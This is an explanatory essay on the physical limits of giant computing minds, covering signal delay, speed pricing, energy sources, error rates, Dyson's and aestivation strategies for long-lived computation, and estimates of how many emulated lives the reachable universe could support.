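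He sketched three machines to show how different the results could be. Zeus is a "Jupiter brain", a solid, planet-sized computer. Uranos is a cloud of collectors and processors around a star, and Chronos is a sphere of quark matter, which is denser than an atomic nucleus.

| Design | Size | Working temperature | Typical signal delay | S | Bits erased per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | 9,000 km radius | 4 K | 0.03 s | 4 × 10^10 | 2.6 × 10^32 |
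| Uranos | Earth's distance from the Sun | 395 K | 660 s | 7 × 10^14 | 7.9 × 10^45 |
| Chronos | 100 km radius | about 10^9 K | 0.0003 s | 3 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^53 |

Zeus has 1.8 times the mass of the Earth and consists mostly of diamond-like carbon. Its size is close to the limit for the material, because gravity would crush the bonds at the centre of a diamond sphere with a radius above about 9,800 kilometres. Most of the interior is wiring, and the processors form a layer only 1,350 metres thick at the surface, where they are easiest to cool. At 4 K it can radiate only 10 billion watts, roughly the output of ten large power stations, so nearly all of its computing has to be reversible.

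Sandberg says Zeus could perform up to 10^49 operations per second, but this assumes 5 × 10^37 processing nodes, and the dimensions he gives leave room for only about 5 × 10^28. If each of those performed one operation per picosecond, the total would be about 5 × 10^40 operations per second. The erasure figure does not depend on the number of nodes.

Uranos has far more power and can erase about 3 × 10^13 times as many bits per second as Zeus, but its signals take 11 minutes on average to pass between distant parts. Chronos is much more speculative. Its core has the mass of about 250,000 Suns, which would normally collapse into a black hole at any radius below 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg supposes that extreme rotation could hold it up. Chronos would also have to store information in quark matter, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

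In the same year, the programmer Robert Bradbury (1999) called Jupiter brains obsolete in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*. He objected that a body the size of Jupiter would melt if it used all of a star's power, and that it would waste most of its energy pumping coolant through a solid interior. Zeus avoids both problems by using very little power. But Sandberg came close to Bradbury's view in a later essay, concluding that a planet-sized computer would have to be reversible or serve mostly as storage, because processors "tend to be hot and small".

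Slowing a machine down can increase its total output. In Sandberg's example, cutting speed to 3 per cent of its original value allows a passively cooled sphere to grow from a radius of 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The larger sphere has a billion times the volume, so it performs about 30 million times as many operations per second.

*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting at MIT where about 25 researchers discussed signal delay in artificial minds built around giant black holes, whose surrounding discs of hot gas can far outshine a star. Signals between processors would take about ten minutes around a Sun-like star, but could take anywhere from days to several years around a giant black hole. The participants suggested that delay may matter more than power in determining whether such a system is one coherent mind or a loose federation.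 Spreading the processors out lets them intercept more energy but makes it harder for them to stay in contact.

They expected large minds to need several "rates of cognition". Local groups of processors would think quickly and independently, while slower layers would combine their results over long periods and shape the goals of the faster ones. Each processor would do as much as possible with nearby data, and the whole system would synchronise only when a result required it. Large amounts of data might travel on physical storage. A storage device orbiting one parsec (3.3 light years) from a black hole of ten million solar masses takes about 30,000 years to go round, but it delivers its data sooner than a typical radio link would once the load reaches about a zettabyte (10^21 bytes).

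The participants thought there might be no limit to the size of a coherent mind if its architecture could adapt to the delays. This was expert discussion of machines nobody knows how to build, so it carries less weight than the light-delay arithmetic. But humans already work in layers to some extent. Sandberg notes that low-level systems in the brain handle most quick reactions, and conscious awareness follows several hundred milliseconds later. *Superintelligence 5* gives a similar example from business. An employee can stop a shoplifter at once, but the company did its own thinking about theft months or years earlier, when it set its procedures.

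So a planet-sized mind could react quickly to local events, but it would be slow to answer a question that required all its knowledge. At a million-fold speed-up, its regions would wait subjective hours for signals from each other, and they might come to resemble separate minds that exchange messages.

### What speed costs

Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation for an hour of clock time to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. A given amount of thinking would therefore cost about the same at any speed in this range.

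At low speeds, cost stops being proportional to speed because of memory. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a slow emulation needs about as much memory as a fast one, so once memory is the main expense, slowing down further saves little. Hanson calls the upper end of the proportional range the "top cheap" speed, beyond which cost rises more than proportionally. He expects most working emulations to run at about 1,000 times human speed, with managers and programmers among the faster ones because a fast mind can coordinate more tasks. The top cheap speed would be lower where energy and cooling are expensive.

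AI developers now charge more for faster service, and their prices give a rough check on how cost rises with speed in present systems. They charge per token, which corresponds to the cost per thought in Hanson's account. Faster service costs more per token, whereas in his proportional range it would cost the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that Anthropic charged up to six times the standard price for Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the speed. For Opus 4.8, the same gain in speed only doubled the price, from $25 to $50 per million output tokens, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026) gives the same two prices for Opus 4.8's successor.

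A customer who keeps the faster Opus 5 busy therefore pays five times as much per second for 2.5 times the speed. This is probably because a chip can serve many customers at once, but must serve fewer to give each one faster output. The price per token also doubles for OpenAI's leading model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $50 per million output tokens, and *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, a page from the reseller Vercel, lists $100. Prices include profit and reflect demand, so they are weak evidence of the physical resources that faster output requires. They can also change quickly, as when Anthropic's price for faster output fell from six times its standard price to twice.

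Different hardware can bring larger gains. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol on equipment from the chipmaker Cerebras at up to 14 times the standard speed, or 750 tokens per second. VentureBeat (2026) reported an independently verified test in which Cerebras ran another company's model, Kimi K2.6, at 981 tokens per second, 6.7 times as fast as the fastest provider using ordinary graphics processors. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole wafer of silicon, which keeps memory and arithmetic close together. This is consistent with the light-delay calculation, which predicts an advantage from small size.

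At three-quarters of a word per token, 750 tokens per second is more than 200 times the pace of ordinary speech. Text generation at this speed is already commercially available, though writing speed is a rough proxy for subjective time.

### What extra thinking buys

Developers also let customers choose how much a model thinks before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 each have five effort settings, from "low" to "max", and customers pay the same rate for Opus 5's thinking as for its output. At higher settings the model generates more tokens, so the customer pays more and, at a fixed speed, waits longer. A faster service can shorten the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

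Additional computing can bring smaller and smaller gains. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its attempts are independent, and it can recognise a correct answer. Ten attempts give it a 65 per cent chance of success, twenty give it 88 per cent and forty give it 98.5 per cent. Real attempts often share the same mistakes, which makes the gains shrink sooner, and repetition doesn't help a model that has no chance of solving the problem.

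Working in sequence can do better, because each attempt can build on the last. *Superintelligence 5* compares one person thinking at ten times normal speed with ten people thinking at normal speed. If the task is to find a fact on the internet, the fast person should find it about ten times sooner than a normal person, while ten people searching separately would be only slightly faster than one. *Superintelligence 5* tentatively suggests that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable group could, at least as well. A possible exception is that groups combine different knowledge and approaches, although one fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

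Even a fast mind may get diminishing returns. In the discussion below the summary, one commenter says he measured scientific progress against four lists of important advances and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He had not published the analysis, so the figure deserves little trust. The commenters debated the cause of the fall, which greatly affects how much speed would help. The first commenter attributes the fall to organisation, because a scientific community can absorb only so many results. A single fast mind would largely escape that problem. Another commenter, who worked on the carbon material graphene, says that the easy experiments were used up and each new one was much harder than the last. A fast mind would face the same harder problems and would still have to wait for the experiments.

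## How long could it keep running?

Running time can mean clock time or subjective time. A mind switched off for ten million years of clock time experiences none of it. Stars burn out and materials decay as clock time passes, so it determines which energy stores are left and how much repair a machine needs. Subjective time depends on how many operations the mind can run on the remaining energy.

A single human-like mind would need very little fuel. At 3 × 10^17 operations per subjective second, it would draw about 21 kilowatts on NVIDIA's Rubin hardware at normal speed. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium turns 0.7 per cent of its mass into energy, enough to run the mind for nearly a thousand years. Running it for ten billion years would take about 10,000 tonnes of hydrogen. At the Landauer limit for 3 K, a kilogram would last more than two trillion years. Fuel needs become large only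 for much larger minds, great numbers of minds, or periods far longer than the age of the universe.

### Energy stores from stars to black holes

A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years. It turns only 0.07 per cent of its mass into light in that time, according to a formula Sandberg and colleagues use for the lifetime output of stars. Red dwarfs, the smallest stars, burn their hydrogen far more slowly. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman estimate that very light stars last roughly 200 times the present age of the universe, or nearly three trillion years.

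A store of unburned matter can supply energy for longer than any star, because its owner decides how fast to use it. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) lists the share of a fuel's rest energy (the energy equivalent of its mass) that different processes release. The last column below uses those shares to show how long one solar mass of fuel would last if it released energy at the Sun's current rate.

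| Process | Share of rest energy released | Time one solar mass would last |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the Sun to shine | 0.07% | 10 billion years |
| Fusing hydrogen into helium | 0.7% | 100 billion years |
| Dropping matter into a fast-spinning black hole | 32% | 4.7 trillion years |
| Converting all of it | 100% | 15 trillion years |

At humanity's present power use, about 1.9 × 10^13 watts, the energy in the last row would last 3 × 10^26 years. However, nobody knows a practical way to convert all of a fuel's mass into energy. Antimatter could do this, but making it takes at least as much energy as it releases.

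A civilization that wants to store matter for very long periods has to collect it before galaxies lose their stars. In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) estimated that close encounters between stars will empty a galaxy in about 10^19 years. Between 90 and 99 per cent of its mass probably escapes into space, and the rest falls into a black hole at the centre.

Black holes outlast everything else on the list. They slowly lose mass as heat radiation, a process Stephen Hawking predicted, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the mass. By the standard formula, a hole with the mass of the Sun lasts about 2 × 10^67 years, and one a billion times heavier lasts 2 × 10^94. But the solar-mass hole gives off only 9 × 10^-29 watts, and it emits more energy than it absorbs only once the sky is colder than the hole's temperature of 6 × 10^-8 K. Even at that temperature, one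 human-like mind running at the Landauer limit would need the output of about 2 × 10^15 such holes. A civilization would get more power by dropping matter into a black hole or drawing on its spin, which can hold up to 29 per cent of the hole's mass as energy.

### What wears a machine out

Heat can push a bit over the energy barrier between its two states, and the bit can also tunnel, which means passing through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. Sandberg and colleagues give the approximate odds:

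**chance of a heat error ∝ e^(−E/kT)**

**chance of tunnelling ∝ e^(−2r√(2mE)/ħ)**

Here E is the height of the barrier, r is the size of the bit, m is the mass of whatever moves when the bit flips, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Temperature appears only in the upper formula, so cooling stops helping at about 10^-8 K, where tunnelling becomes the main source of errors. Below that temperature, a designer has to make bits larger or heavier to reduce errors further. Doubling a bit's size squares the chance of tunnelling, so odds of one in 10^20 become one in 10^40.

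Repairing stored data takes little energy. Suppose a mind has 10^15 bits of memory, Moravec's upper estimate for a brain, and every bit flips once a year. Resetting them all at 3 K takes 3 × 10^-8 joules a year. Over 10^34 years that adds up to less energy than the Sun gives off in one second. (Finding the errors and replacing broken parts would take more.)

Accidents such as meteor strikes can destroy a whole machine, so a long-lived mind needs copies. Sandberg and colleagues cite a proof that a system can have a real chance of surviving forever if it keeps adding copies, even at a slower and slower rate. Suppose each copy has a 50% chance of failing in any century, and the survivors replace the lost ones. With n copies, the chance of losing all of them in a century is 1 in 2^n. Adding two copies every time the system's age doubles cuts that chance to a quarter with each doubling, so the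 risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total. On this schedule, a system would need only about 210 copies after 10^34 years. The proof assumes that the copies fail independently, which would not be true in a war or if they shared a design fault.

Making more copies doesn't help if matter itself decays. Some theories predict that protons eventually break up into lighter particles, though nobody has seen it happen. Sandberg and colleagues put the timescale at 10^34 years or more. At 10^34 years, a kilogram of matter would lose one proton or neutron about every 17 million years. A machine could easily repair each loss, but after 10^34 years nearly two-thirds of its material would be gone. If protons are stable, Dyson's calculation gives solid objects about 10^65 years before quantum tunnelling lets their atoms drift like those in a liquid.

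### Dyson's plan for endless life

Dyson asked whether life could go on forever with a limited store of energy. He assumed that protons are stable and that the universe will keep expanding and cooling without the expansion speeding up, which fitted the evidence in 1979. He also assumed that a mind depends on its structure and could move into whatever material suited it.

His central assumption is a scaling law. Copy a creature so that all its internal energies are half as large, and put the copy in surroundings at half the temperature. Dyson proposed that the copy would have the same experiences at half the speed. Subjective time then passes at a rate proportional to temperature, and the creature needs this much power:

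**power = k f Q T²**

Q is the entropy produced in one moment of experience, about 10^23 for a human in units of Boltzmann's constant k, and f sets the pace of thought, which is one such moment per second at 300 K. Power is proportional to T² because the energy that each unit of entropy carries away and the pace of thought are both proportional to T. A creature at half the temperature thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half the energy. If its temperature fell in inverse proportion to its age, its subjective time would grow without limit while its total energy use stayed finite.

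This simple version fails because the creature must also get rid of its heat. Dyson calculated that as the temperature T drops, the heat a body's electrons can radiate falls at least as fast as T³, while the creature's heat production falls only as T². Below some temperature, the creature therefore makes heat faster than it can shed it. For one human mind with a kilogram of radiator, that temperature is about 3 × 10^-16 K.

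Dyson proposed that the creature hibernate. It would think in short bursts and keep radiating heat while it sleeps, and the sleeps would get longer as the universe cools. Suppose the creature's temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall as t^-p, where t is its age. Then its subjective time grows without limit if p is at most 1/2, and its total energy use stays finite if p is more than 1/3. A finite store of energy is therefore enough for endless experience if p is between 1/3 and 1/2.

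For example, suppose p = 0.4 and a civilization starts the plan when it is a million years old, living one subjective year per clock year at first.

| Clock age | Temperature compared with the start | Subjective years lived | Share of energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 years | 1% | 45 million | 90% |
| 10^16 years | 0.01% | 495 million | 99% |
| 10^21 years | 0.0001% | 5 billion | 99.9% |

Each row contains about ten times as much life as the one before, and it uses only nine-tenths of whatever energy was left.

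### Krauss and Starkman's reply

Krauss and Starkman argued that the plan fails in any universe that keeps expanding. The sleepers need an alarm clock to wake them, and any alarm clock uses energy and eventually breaks. Backups only postpone the failure, because the civilization can gather only a finite amount of matter. Cooling also gets harder, because once the typical wavelength of the heat radiation is much longer than the radiator, it emits far less than Dyson's formula allows.

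Krauss and Starkman also consider minds that abandon the scaling law and compute reversibly, using almost no energy per step. Such a mind has a finite memory, so it has to erase something whenever it observes the world or starts a new problem. A finite machine also has only a finite number of states, so it could run forever only by shuffling the same data. They compare this to nirvana and don't count it as life.

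Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson answered that his argument still works for analog computers, which don't store information as separate digits. Vidal adds, citing Dyson's later writing, that the plan does not work if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Astronomers found evidence in the late 1990s that it is accelerating, so the dispute over analog computers matters less than it did. Krauss and Starkman also acknowledge gaps in their general argument. They set aside exotic possibilities such as sending information into new "baby universes", and they stress that their limits lie beyond 10^50 years, by which time other problems may well have ended life.

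### The lowest temperature

In an accelerating universe, space between distant galaxies grows so fast that light from beyond a certain distance never arrives. That boundary is the horizon, and Krauss and Starkman put it at about 18 billion light years. Quantum theory predicts that the horizon gives off faint heat radiation, as a black hole does, at a temperature

**T = ħH / 2πk**

where H is the expansion rate. Today's rate gives about 2.7 × 10^-30 K. Gurses has a more recent figure of 2.2 × 10^-30 K, which uses the slightly lower rate that the expansion will settle at.

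The cosmic background radiation will keep cooling until it is fainter than the radiation from the cosmic horizon. After that, waiting brings no further cooling, and a refrigerator would save no energy overall. The horizon's radiation can't serve as a power source, because cooling a body enough for the radiation to warm it takes more energy than anyone could get back. At the horizon's temperature of 2.7 × 10^-30 K, erasing a bit takes at least 2.6 × 10^-53 joules, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of erasures.

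In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how many erasures a civilization would have enough energy to perform. They imagined self-copying machines spreading out from a central point at nearly the speed of light. Each machine turns the matter around it into radiation and beams the energy back to the centre. Nothing can get back from more than halfway to the horizon, so only an eighth of the volume within the horizon is useful. The expansion of the universe stretches the light on its way back, so on average only an eighth of the energy arrives. The centre therefore collects at most 1/64 of the energy that matter within the horizon holds today, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, the rest energy of 2 × 10^20 Suns.

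Dividing 3.5 × 10^67 by 2.6 × 10^-53 gives about 1.3 × 10^120 erasures, in line with the 1.35 × 10^120 that Krauss and Starkman report. With that many erasures, a human-like mind that erased a bit with every operation could live for 1.4 × 10^95 subjective years. They find that leaving the energy where it is and using a network of distant computers to compute on the spot would allow only about a sixth as much processing, because each computer loses contact with the centre after a limited time.

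The total applies only to one observer and to irreversible operations. A reversible machine with one error in 10^10 steps might get about 4 × 10^128 steps from the same energy. Gurses sets a looser limit of about 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations, based on how much entropy the region inside the horizon can hold. That limit applies however a civilization gets its energy. Both limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant. Krauss and Starkman find that if it grows stronger, the limit is much tighter and computing early is better than waiting. If it fades away, there may be no lowest temperature, and the case against endless life depends on their earlier arguments about clocks and memory.

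### Sleeping until the universe is cold

If erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, a civilization might do better to save its energy until the universe is colder. In 2017, Sandberg and colleagues called this strategy aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer, and offered it as an explanation for why nobody has seen aliens. Cooling from 3 K to 2.7 × 10^-30 K would let each joule erase about 10^30 times as many bits. The mass of the Earth alone could then power more computation in the far future than the whole observable universe could today.

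They expected the background to reach its lowest temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, but their formula gives 1.0 to 1.2 trillion, depending on the expansion rate used. The wait could also end earlier, after about 270 billion years, when the background cools to 10^-8 K and tunnelling becomes the main source of errors.

Few civilizations could get the full 10^30, because running a computer heats it. A spherical computer 50 megaparsecs in radius (163 million light years), about as large as a supercluster of galaxies, would settle at 2.8 × 10^-11 K while using one watt. That is about ten billion billion times warmer than the sky around it. Using energy 10,000 times more slowly makes the machine only ten times colder, which allows ten times as many erasures in total.

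Sandberg and colleagues applied this to a civilization that uses up all the ordinary matter in a supercluster. The table shows each plan's gain over erasing bits at 3 K today.

| Plan | Working temperature | Power | Running time | Bits erased | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish before protons decay | 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 5.7 × 10^21 W | 10^33 years | 10^90 | 400,000 |
| Run where tunnelling takes over | 10^-8 K | 10^10 W | 6 × 10^44 years | 10^93 | 300 million |
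| Run near the lowest temperature | 10^-30 K | 10^-75 W | 10^130 years | 10^115 | 10^30 |

The paper gives 10^80 erasures for the first plan, but its own figures for power, temperature and running time imply about 10^90. The slower plans only work if protons last far longer than 10^34 years. In the slowest, the civilization would also have to pause for about 10^17 years after each erasure while the heat leaked away. If protons decay on the expected timescale, a gain of several hundred thousand times is a better estimate than 10^30. That gain would still be enormous, and the sky would be cold enough for it in about 200 billion years.

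Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the civilization's discount rate, which is how much less it values a benefit for each year of delay. The number of erasures per joule grows at the expansion rate, about seven billionths of one per cent a year. A civilization that discounts by calendar time at a higher rate would rather compute now. Waiting also loses on average if the yearly chance of losing the whole store exceeds the expansion rate.

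Sandberg and colleagues give reasons to expect very low discount rates. A mature civilization may have removed most threats to its survival, and some philosophers hold that one shouldn't discount well-being at all, even if it makes sense to discount the price of goods. A mind can also switch itself off, and if it discounts by subjective time, sleeping for 200 billion years doesn't lower the value it places on what comes afterward. But the risk of theft or accident still accumulates while it sleeps.

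They also assume that the civilization has solved its coordination problems well enough to act as a singleton. Otherwise any group that woke early could use energy the others were saving, and fear of this would give every group a reason to wake first. Rivals from outside could also take the saved energy. They propose leaving automatic guards running, which would have to stop both outsiders and early wakers for hundreds of billions of years.

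### Using cold matter now

Charles Bennett, who showed how to compute reversibly, and two colleagues objected to the physics of the plan in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019). They argue that the scarce resource is negentropy, not energy. Negentropy is the difference between a system's entropy and the most it could have, and one bit of it is enough to erase one bit of data at any temperature. Sandberg and colleagues get their result by assuming, in effect, that the entropy from erased bits must go into the background radiation, in which case a colder sky does save energy.

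But the universe is full of matter that could absorb the entropy, so it need not go into the sky. An engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power a machine that erases bits and moves their entropy into the colder body. This can continue until the two temperatures are equal.

Erasing bits this way doesn't use up the later bonus either, because the heat stays in a body that the civilization controls. When the sky is far colder than that body, an engine running between the two can use the heat again. The civilization loses the bonus only if it lets the heat escape into the sky too soon.

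Bennett and colleagues accept that waiting would pay once all the accessible matter has reached a common temperature. For a store with a fixed heat capacity C at temperature T_R, with the sky at T, the number of bits an ideal engine can erase is

**N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))**

Suppose the store is at 3 K and the sky cools to 0.03 K. If a civilization waits until the sky reaches 0.03 K to use the temperature difference, the bracket is about 94. If it uses the difference once when the sky is at 0.3 K and again at 0.03 K, the two brackets add up to only about 13. If it keeps the store at the sky's temperature throughout the cooling, the total is zero.

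Even then, a civilization could instead wall off some of the background radiation and use it as a new cold body. The authors conclude that waiting makes sense only for a civilization that already controls all the matter within reach and has used up its temperature differences. Until then, the cooling sky is a reason to take control of more matter, even inert matter, since anything left alone leaks entropy into the sky.

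Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that their summary of his argument was fair, though he and his co-authors did not endorse the model they built from it. That simple model needs near-perfect insulation for hundreds of billions of years and treats the background radiation as an unlimited sink. Bennett and colleagues point out that there may be too few photons within reach for that, which could undermine both sides. They also note that running slowly reduces friction but leaves more time for errors to build up, so there is a best speed that does not depend on the temperature of the sky.

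The objection defeats the claim that a civilization should sleep through the present era to get the most computation. The original argument is still a reason to avoid waste, because heat radiated into today's sky can't be used again in a colder one. If storing heat for that long proves impractical, a civilization would still have some reason to put off its heaviest computing. Gurses's limit of 5 × 10^122 total irreversible operations applies whether the entropy goes into radiation or matter.

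## How many minds could be created?

The number of minds that a supply of energy could run equals the operations it can power divided by the operations one mind needs. Physicists can give a fairly firm figure for the first number, but neuroscientists do not yet have one for the second. AI Impacts (2015) found published estimates for the human brain ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second, so the same supply could run 10^16 times as many minds at the lowest estimate as at the highest.

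### The cost of one mind

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the computing power needed to emulate the brain at different levels of detail. For each level, it multiplies the number of parts a program would have to track by the operations needed to update each part and the number of updates per second. The least demanding model for which it gives an estimate treats the brain as 10^8 groups of neurons with 10^13 connections. At one operation per connection and 100 updates per second, this model needs 10^15 operations per second.

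The last column below adds the power each model would draw at 300 K if every operation erased one bit.

| What the program tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Power at the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 3 microwatts |
| Individual neurons and connections | 8,000 | 10^18 | 3 milliwatts |
| Electrical state of each small part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 29 W |
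| Chemicals in each part | 10^6 | 10^25 | 29 kW |
| Where protein complexes are, and in what state | 10^9 | 10^30 | 2.9 GW |
| Every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^22 W |

A more detailed simulation needs more computation because the program has more parts to track and usually has to update them more often. The model of individual neurons takes 1,000 steps per second, while the molecular model takes 10^15. Running a single mind with the molecular model would take more than 100,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

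The second row seems to contain an arithmetic error. Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^15 connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. Bostrom later used 10^18 in his best-known estimate of how many people could live in the future.

Nobody knows which row is right. According to AI Impacts, the workshop's participants thought 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 were the most plausible figures, a ten-million-fold range. The highest published figure, 10^28, comes from a proposal that protein filaments inside neurons compute by switching every nanosecond.

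Some of the lowest estimates are of the computing power needed to do the brain's work, not to copy its parts. Moravec looked at the retina, which engineers understand well enough to program a computer to do its job. He compared the instructions the computer needed with the amount of nervous tissue it replaced, scaled up to the whole brain, and got about 10^14 instructions per second. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, cites this figure alongside an estimate of 10^16 to 10^17 based on the brain's number of synapses (connections between neurons) and how often they fire. He expects better hardware to need considerably less computation, since the brain probably duplicates a lot of its work to make up for noisy, unreliable cells.

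The retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, which also has to learn and remember. But a superintelligence that wanted many minds, and didn't care whether they copied anyone, could look for the design that worked with the fewest resources. An emulation of a particular person would need whatever detail makes that person who they are.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still lists how much detail an emulation needs as a central unresolved question. Researchers have mapped every connection in several adult fruit fly brains, but no one has recorded every electrical spike in more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Simulations on large clusters of graphics processors have approached the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons. Mapping costs have fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for a worm to about $100 for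 a young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain with 10^11 neurons would cost $10 trillion, and human neurons are harder to trace. Once an emulation was finished, further copies would need only hardware and power.

### What memory adds

Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between processors, ahead of raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for modelling brains the size of a mammal's. As a rough comparison, about 29 NVIDIA Rubin processors, at their peak speed for training in four-bit arithmetic, could perform the 10^18 operations per second needed for one such model. But the model also needs 8,000 terabytes of memory, which is around 280 terabytes per processor, and a processor of this kind has a few hundred gigabytes.

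A programmer can sometimes save memory by doing more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom describe Eugene Izhikevich's 2005 simulation of 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections, which ran on only 27 ordinary processors. His program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them, and one second of brain activity took 50 days to compute. This method doesn't suit emulation, because no short formula generates the connections of an actual person's brain.

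Memory looks like a much smaller problem for mature technology. At Drexler's density for molecular storage, even the data for the model that tracks every molecule would fit into about half a cubic metre, though that is several hundred times the volume of a brain.

### From stars to lives

In his 2014 book, Bostrom starts from the resources one mind needs and estimates how many minds the "cosmic endowment" could support. This endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach. He assumes that self-copying probes spread at 99 per cent of the speed of light, that collectors around each star capture most of its light, and that computers use this energy at close to the Landauer limit. He also assumes that no other civilization has already taken these resources.

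| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Operations per second from one star | 10^47 |
| Stars within reach | 2 × 10^20 |
| Operations per second from all of them | 10^67 |
| Time a typical star keeps shining | 10^18 seconds |
| Total operations | 10^85 |
| Operations per second for one emulation | 10^18 |
| Operations for a 100-year life | 10^27 |
| Emulated lives | 10^58 |

*Superintelligence 8* gives the same totals for operations and lives. The intermediate figures also agree with each other, allowing for some generous rounding. A century is about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so a life really takes 3 × 10^27 operations, and the reachable stars together perform 2 × 10^67 operations per second. Without the rounding, the answer is about 6 × 10^57 lives. (The rounding is also why the totals alone imply 3 × 10^17 operations per subjective second, when Bostrom's own input is 10^18.)

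Errors in the astronomy make a modest difference. The Sun will shine for about ten billion years, a third of the time in the table. Probes travelling at half the speed of light would reach about 6 × 10^18 stars, which cuts the total by a factor of about 30. The amount of computation assumed for each mind matters far more. Here are the same 10^85 operations divided among century-long lives that need different amounts of computation.

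| Assumed mind | Operations per second | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| Does the brain's work, by the retina estimate | 10^14 | 3 × 10^61 |
| Copies individual neurons | 10^18 | 3 × 10^57 |
| Copies their electrical state in detail | 10^22 | 3 × 10^53 |
| Copies their chemistry | 10^25 | 3 × 10^50 |
| Copies every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^32 |

Bostrom calls his total of 10^58 lives conservative, and in several respects it is, because he leaves out reversible computing, colder computers and any energy source other than starlight. But his calculation is optimistic in treating two kinds of operation as equivalent. His figure of 10^47 operations per star is roughly the number of single bits that sunlight could erase at room temperature, while the 10^18 operations for an emulation are floating-point operations. Ho and colleagues counted 30 to 3,000 switches per operation for four-bit arithmetic. If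 each switch erased a bit, the total would fall to between 10^54 and 10^56 lives. Reversible circuits could make up for that reduction, so 10^58 is a reasonable middle estimate. But calling it a lower bound assumes both hardware that doesn't exist and a particular level of detail in the emulations.

There would be enough matter for such a population. A star that supports 10^47 operations per second could power 10^29 of Bostrom's emulations at once. If molecular memory is as dense as diamond, the memory to store them all would have less than a thousandth of the Earth's mass, though processors, collectors and radiators would add to that.

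### Lives in bodies

A superintelligence could also create biological humans. Bostrom supposes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so with engineering. If each planet holds a billion people for a billion years and each person lives for a century, 10^16 people would live on each planet over that time. Across 2 × 10^19 planets, that gives about 10^35 lives.

Planets are an inefficient way to house people. If the Earth had a billion inhabitants, there would be about six trillion tonnes of matter per person, nearly all of it deep underground, where it does little except supply gravity. The Earth also misses almost all of the Sun's light. Bostrom thinks that a civilization could support at least a hundred times as many people by taking apart uninhabitable planets to build Earth-like ones, or by housing people more densely.

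In the mid-1970s, the physicist Gerard K. O'Neill proposed rotating space habitats now called O'Neill cylinders. People would live on the inner surface of a hollow cylinder, and its spin would press them against the floor as gravity does on Earth. Bostrom roughly estimates that these habitats could support 10^43 lives, a hundred million times more than on planets but 10^15 times fewer than in emulation.

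To estimate how much of that gap comes from bodies themselves, suppose each resident has 100 square metres of floor and farmland, lit by a kilowatt of sunlight per square metre. Suppose the shell that protects them from radiation weighs ten tonnes per square metre, about as much as the air above each square metre of the Earth. Each person then needs 100 kilowatts and 1,000 tonnes of material. An emulation that takes 10^18 operations per second needs 3 milliwatts at the Landauer limit, about 35 million times less power, and its memory weighs under a tenth of a milligram.

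That explains only about half of the 15 powers of ten between the two totals. Spread over a billion years, 10^43 lives come to 5 × 10^15 people around each star at any time. On these assumptions, they would use about a millionth of the light of a Sun-like star and less than a thousandth of an Earth's mass. Habitats that used all the light for as long as Bostrom's emulations do could support around 2 × 10^50 lives. But matter would run short, because a full set of habitats around the Sun would have twice the mass of Jupiter, which is more than all the planets combined.

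Software could also support fewer people than biological bodies would, if emulating a mind took enough computation. An emulation that needed more than about 3 × 10^25 operations per second would draw more than 100 kilowatts, even with ideal hardware at room temperature. If minds depended on the detailed chemistry of neurons, a mind in software would therefore need roughly as much energy as a body in a habitat. If they depended on every molecule, even Bostrom's thinly settled planets would support more people than all the computers. His preference for software depends on the assumption that minds don't need that much detail.

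### What a simulated world needs besides minds

Emulated people would need a simulated environment, and Sandberg and Bostrom consider two kinds. An adequate environment gives the brain enough input to function, and a video game engine may already provide that. A convincing environment is hard to tell from reality, and they think it is necessary only if the long-term well-being of the emulated people is at stake. They estimate that a convincing environment would take several hundred trillion operations per second, and a detailed simulated body about a hundred trillion.

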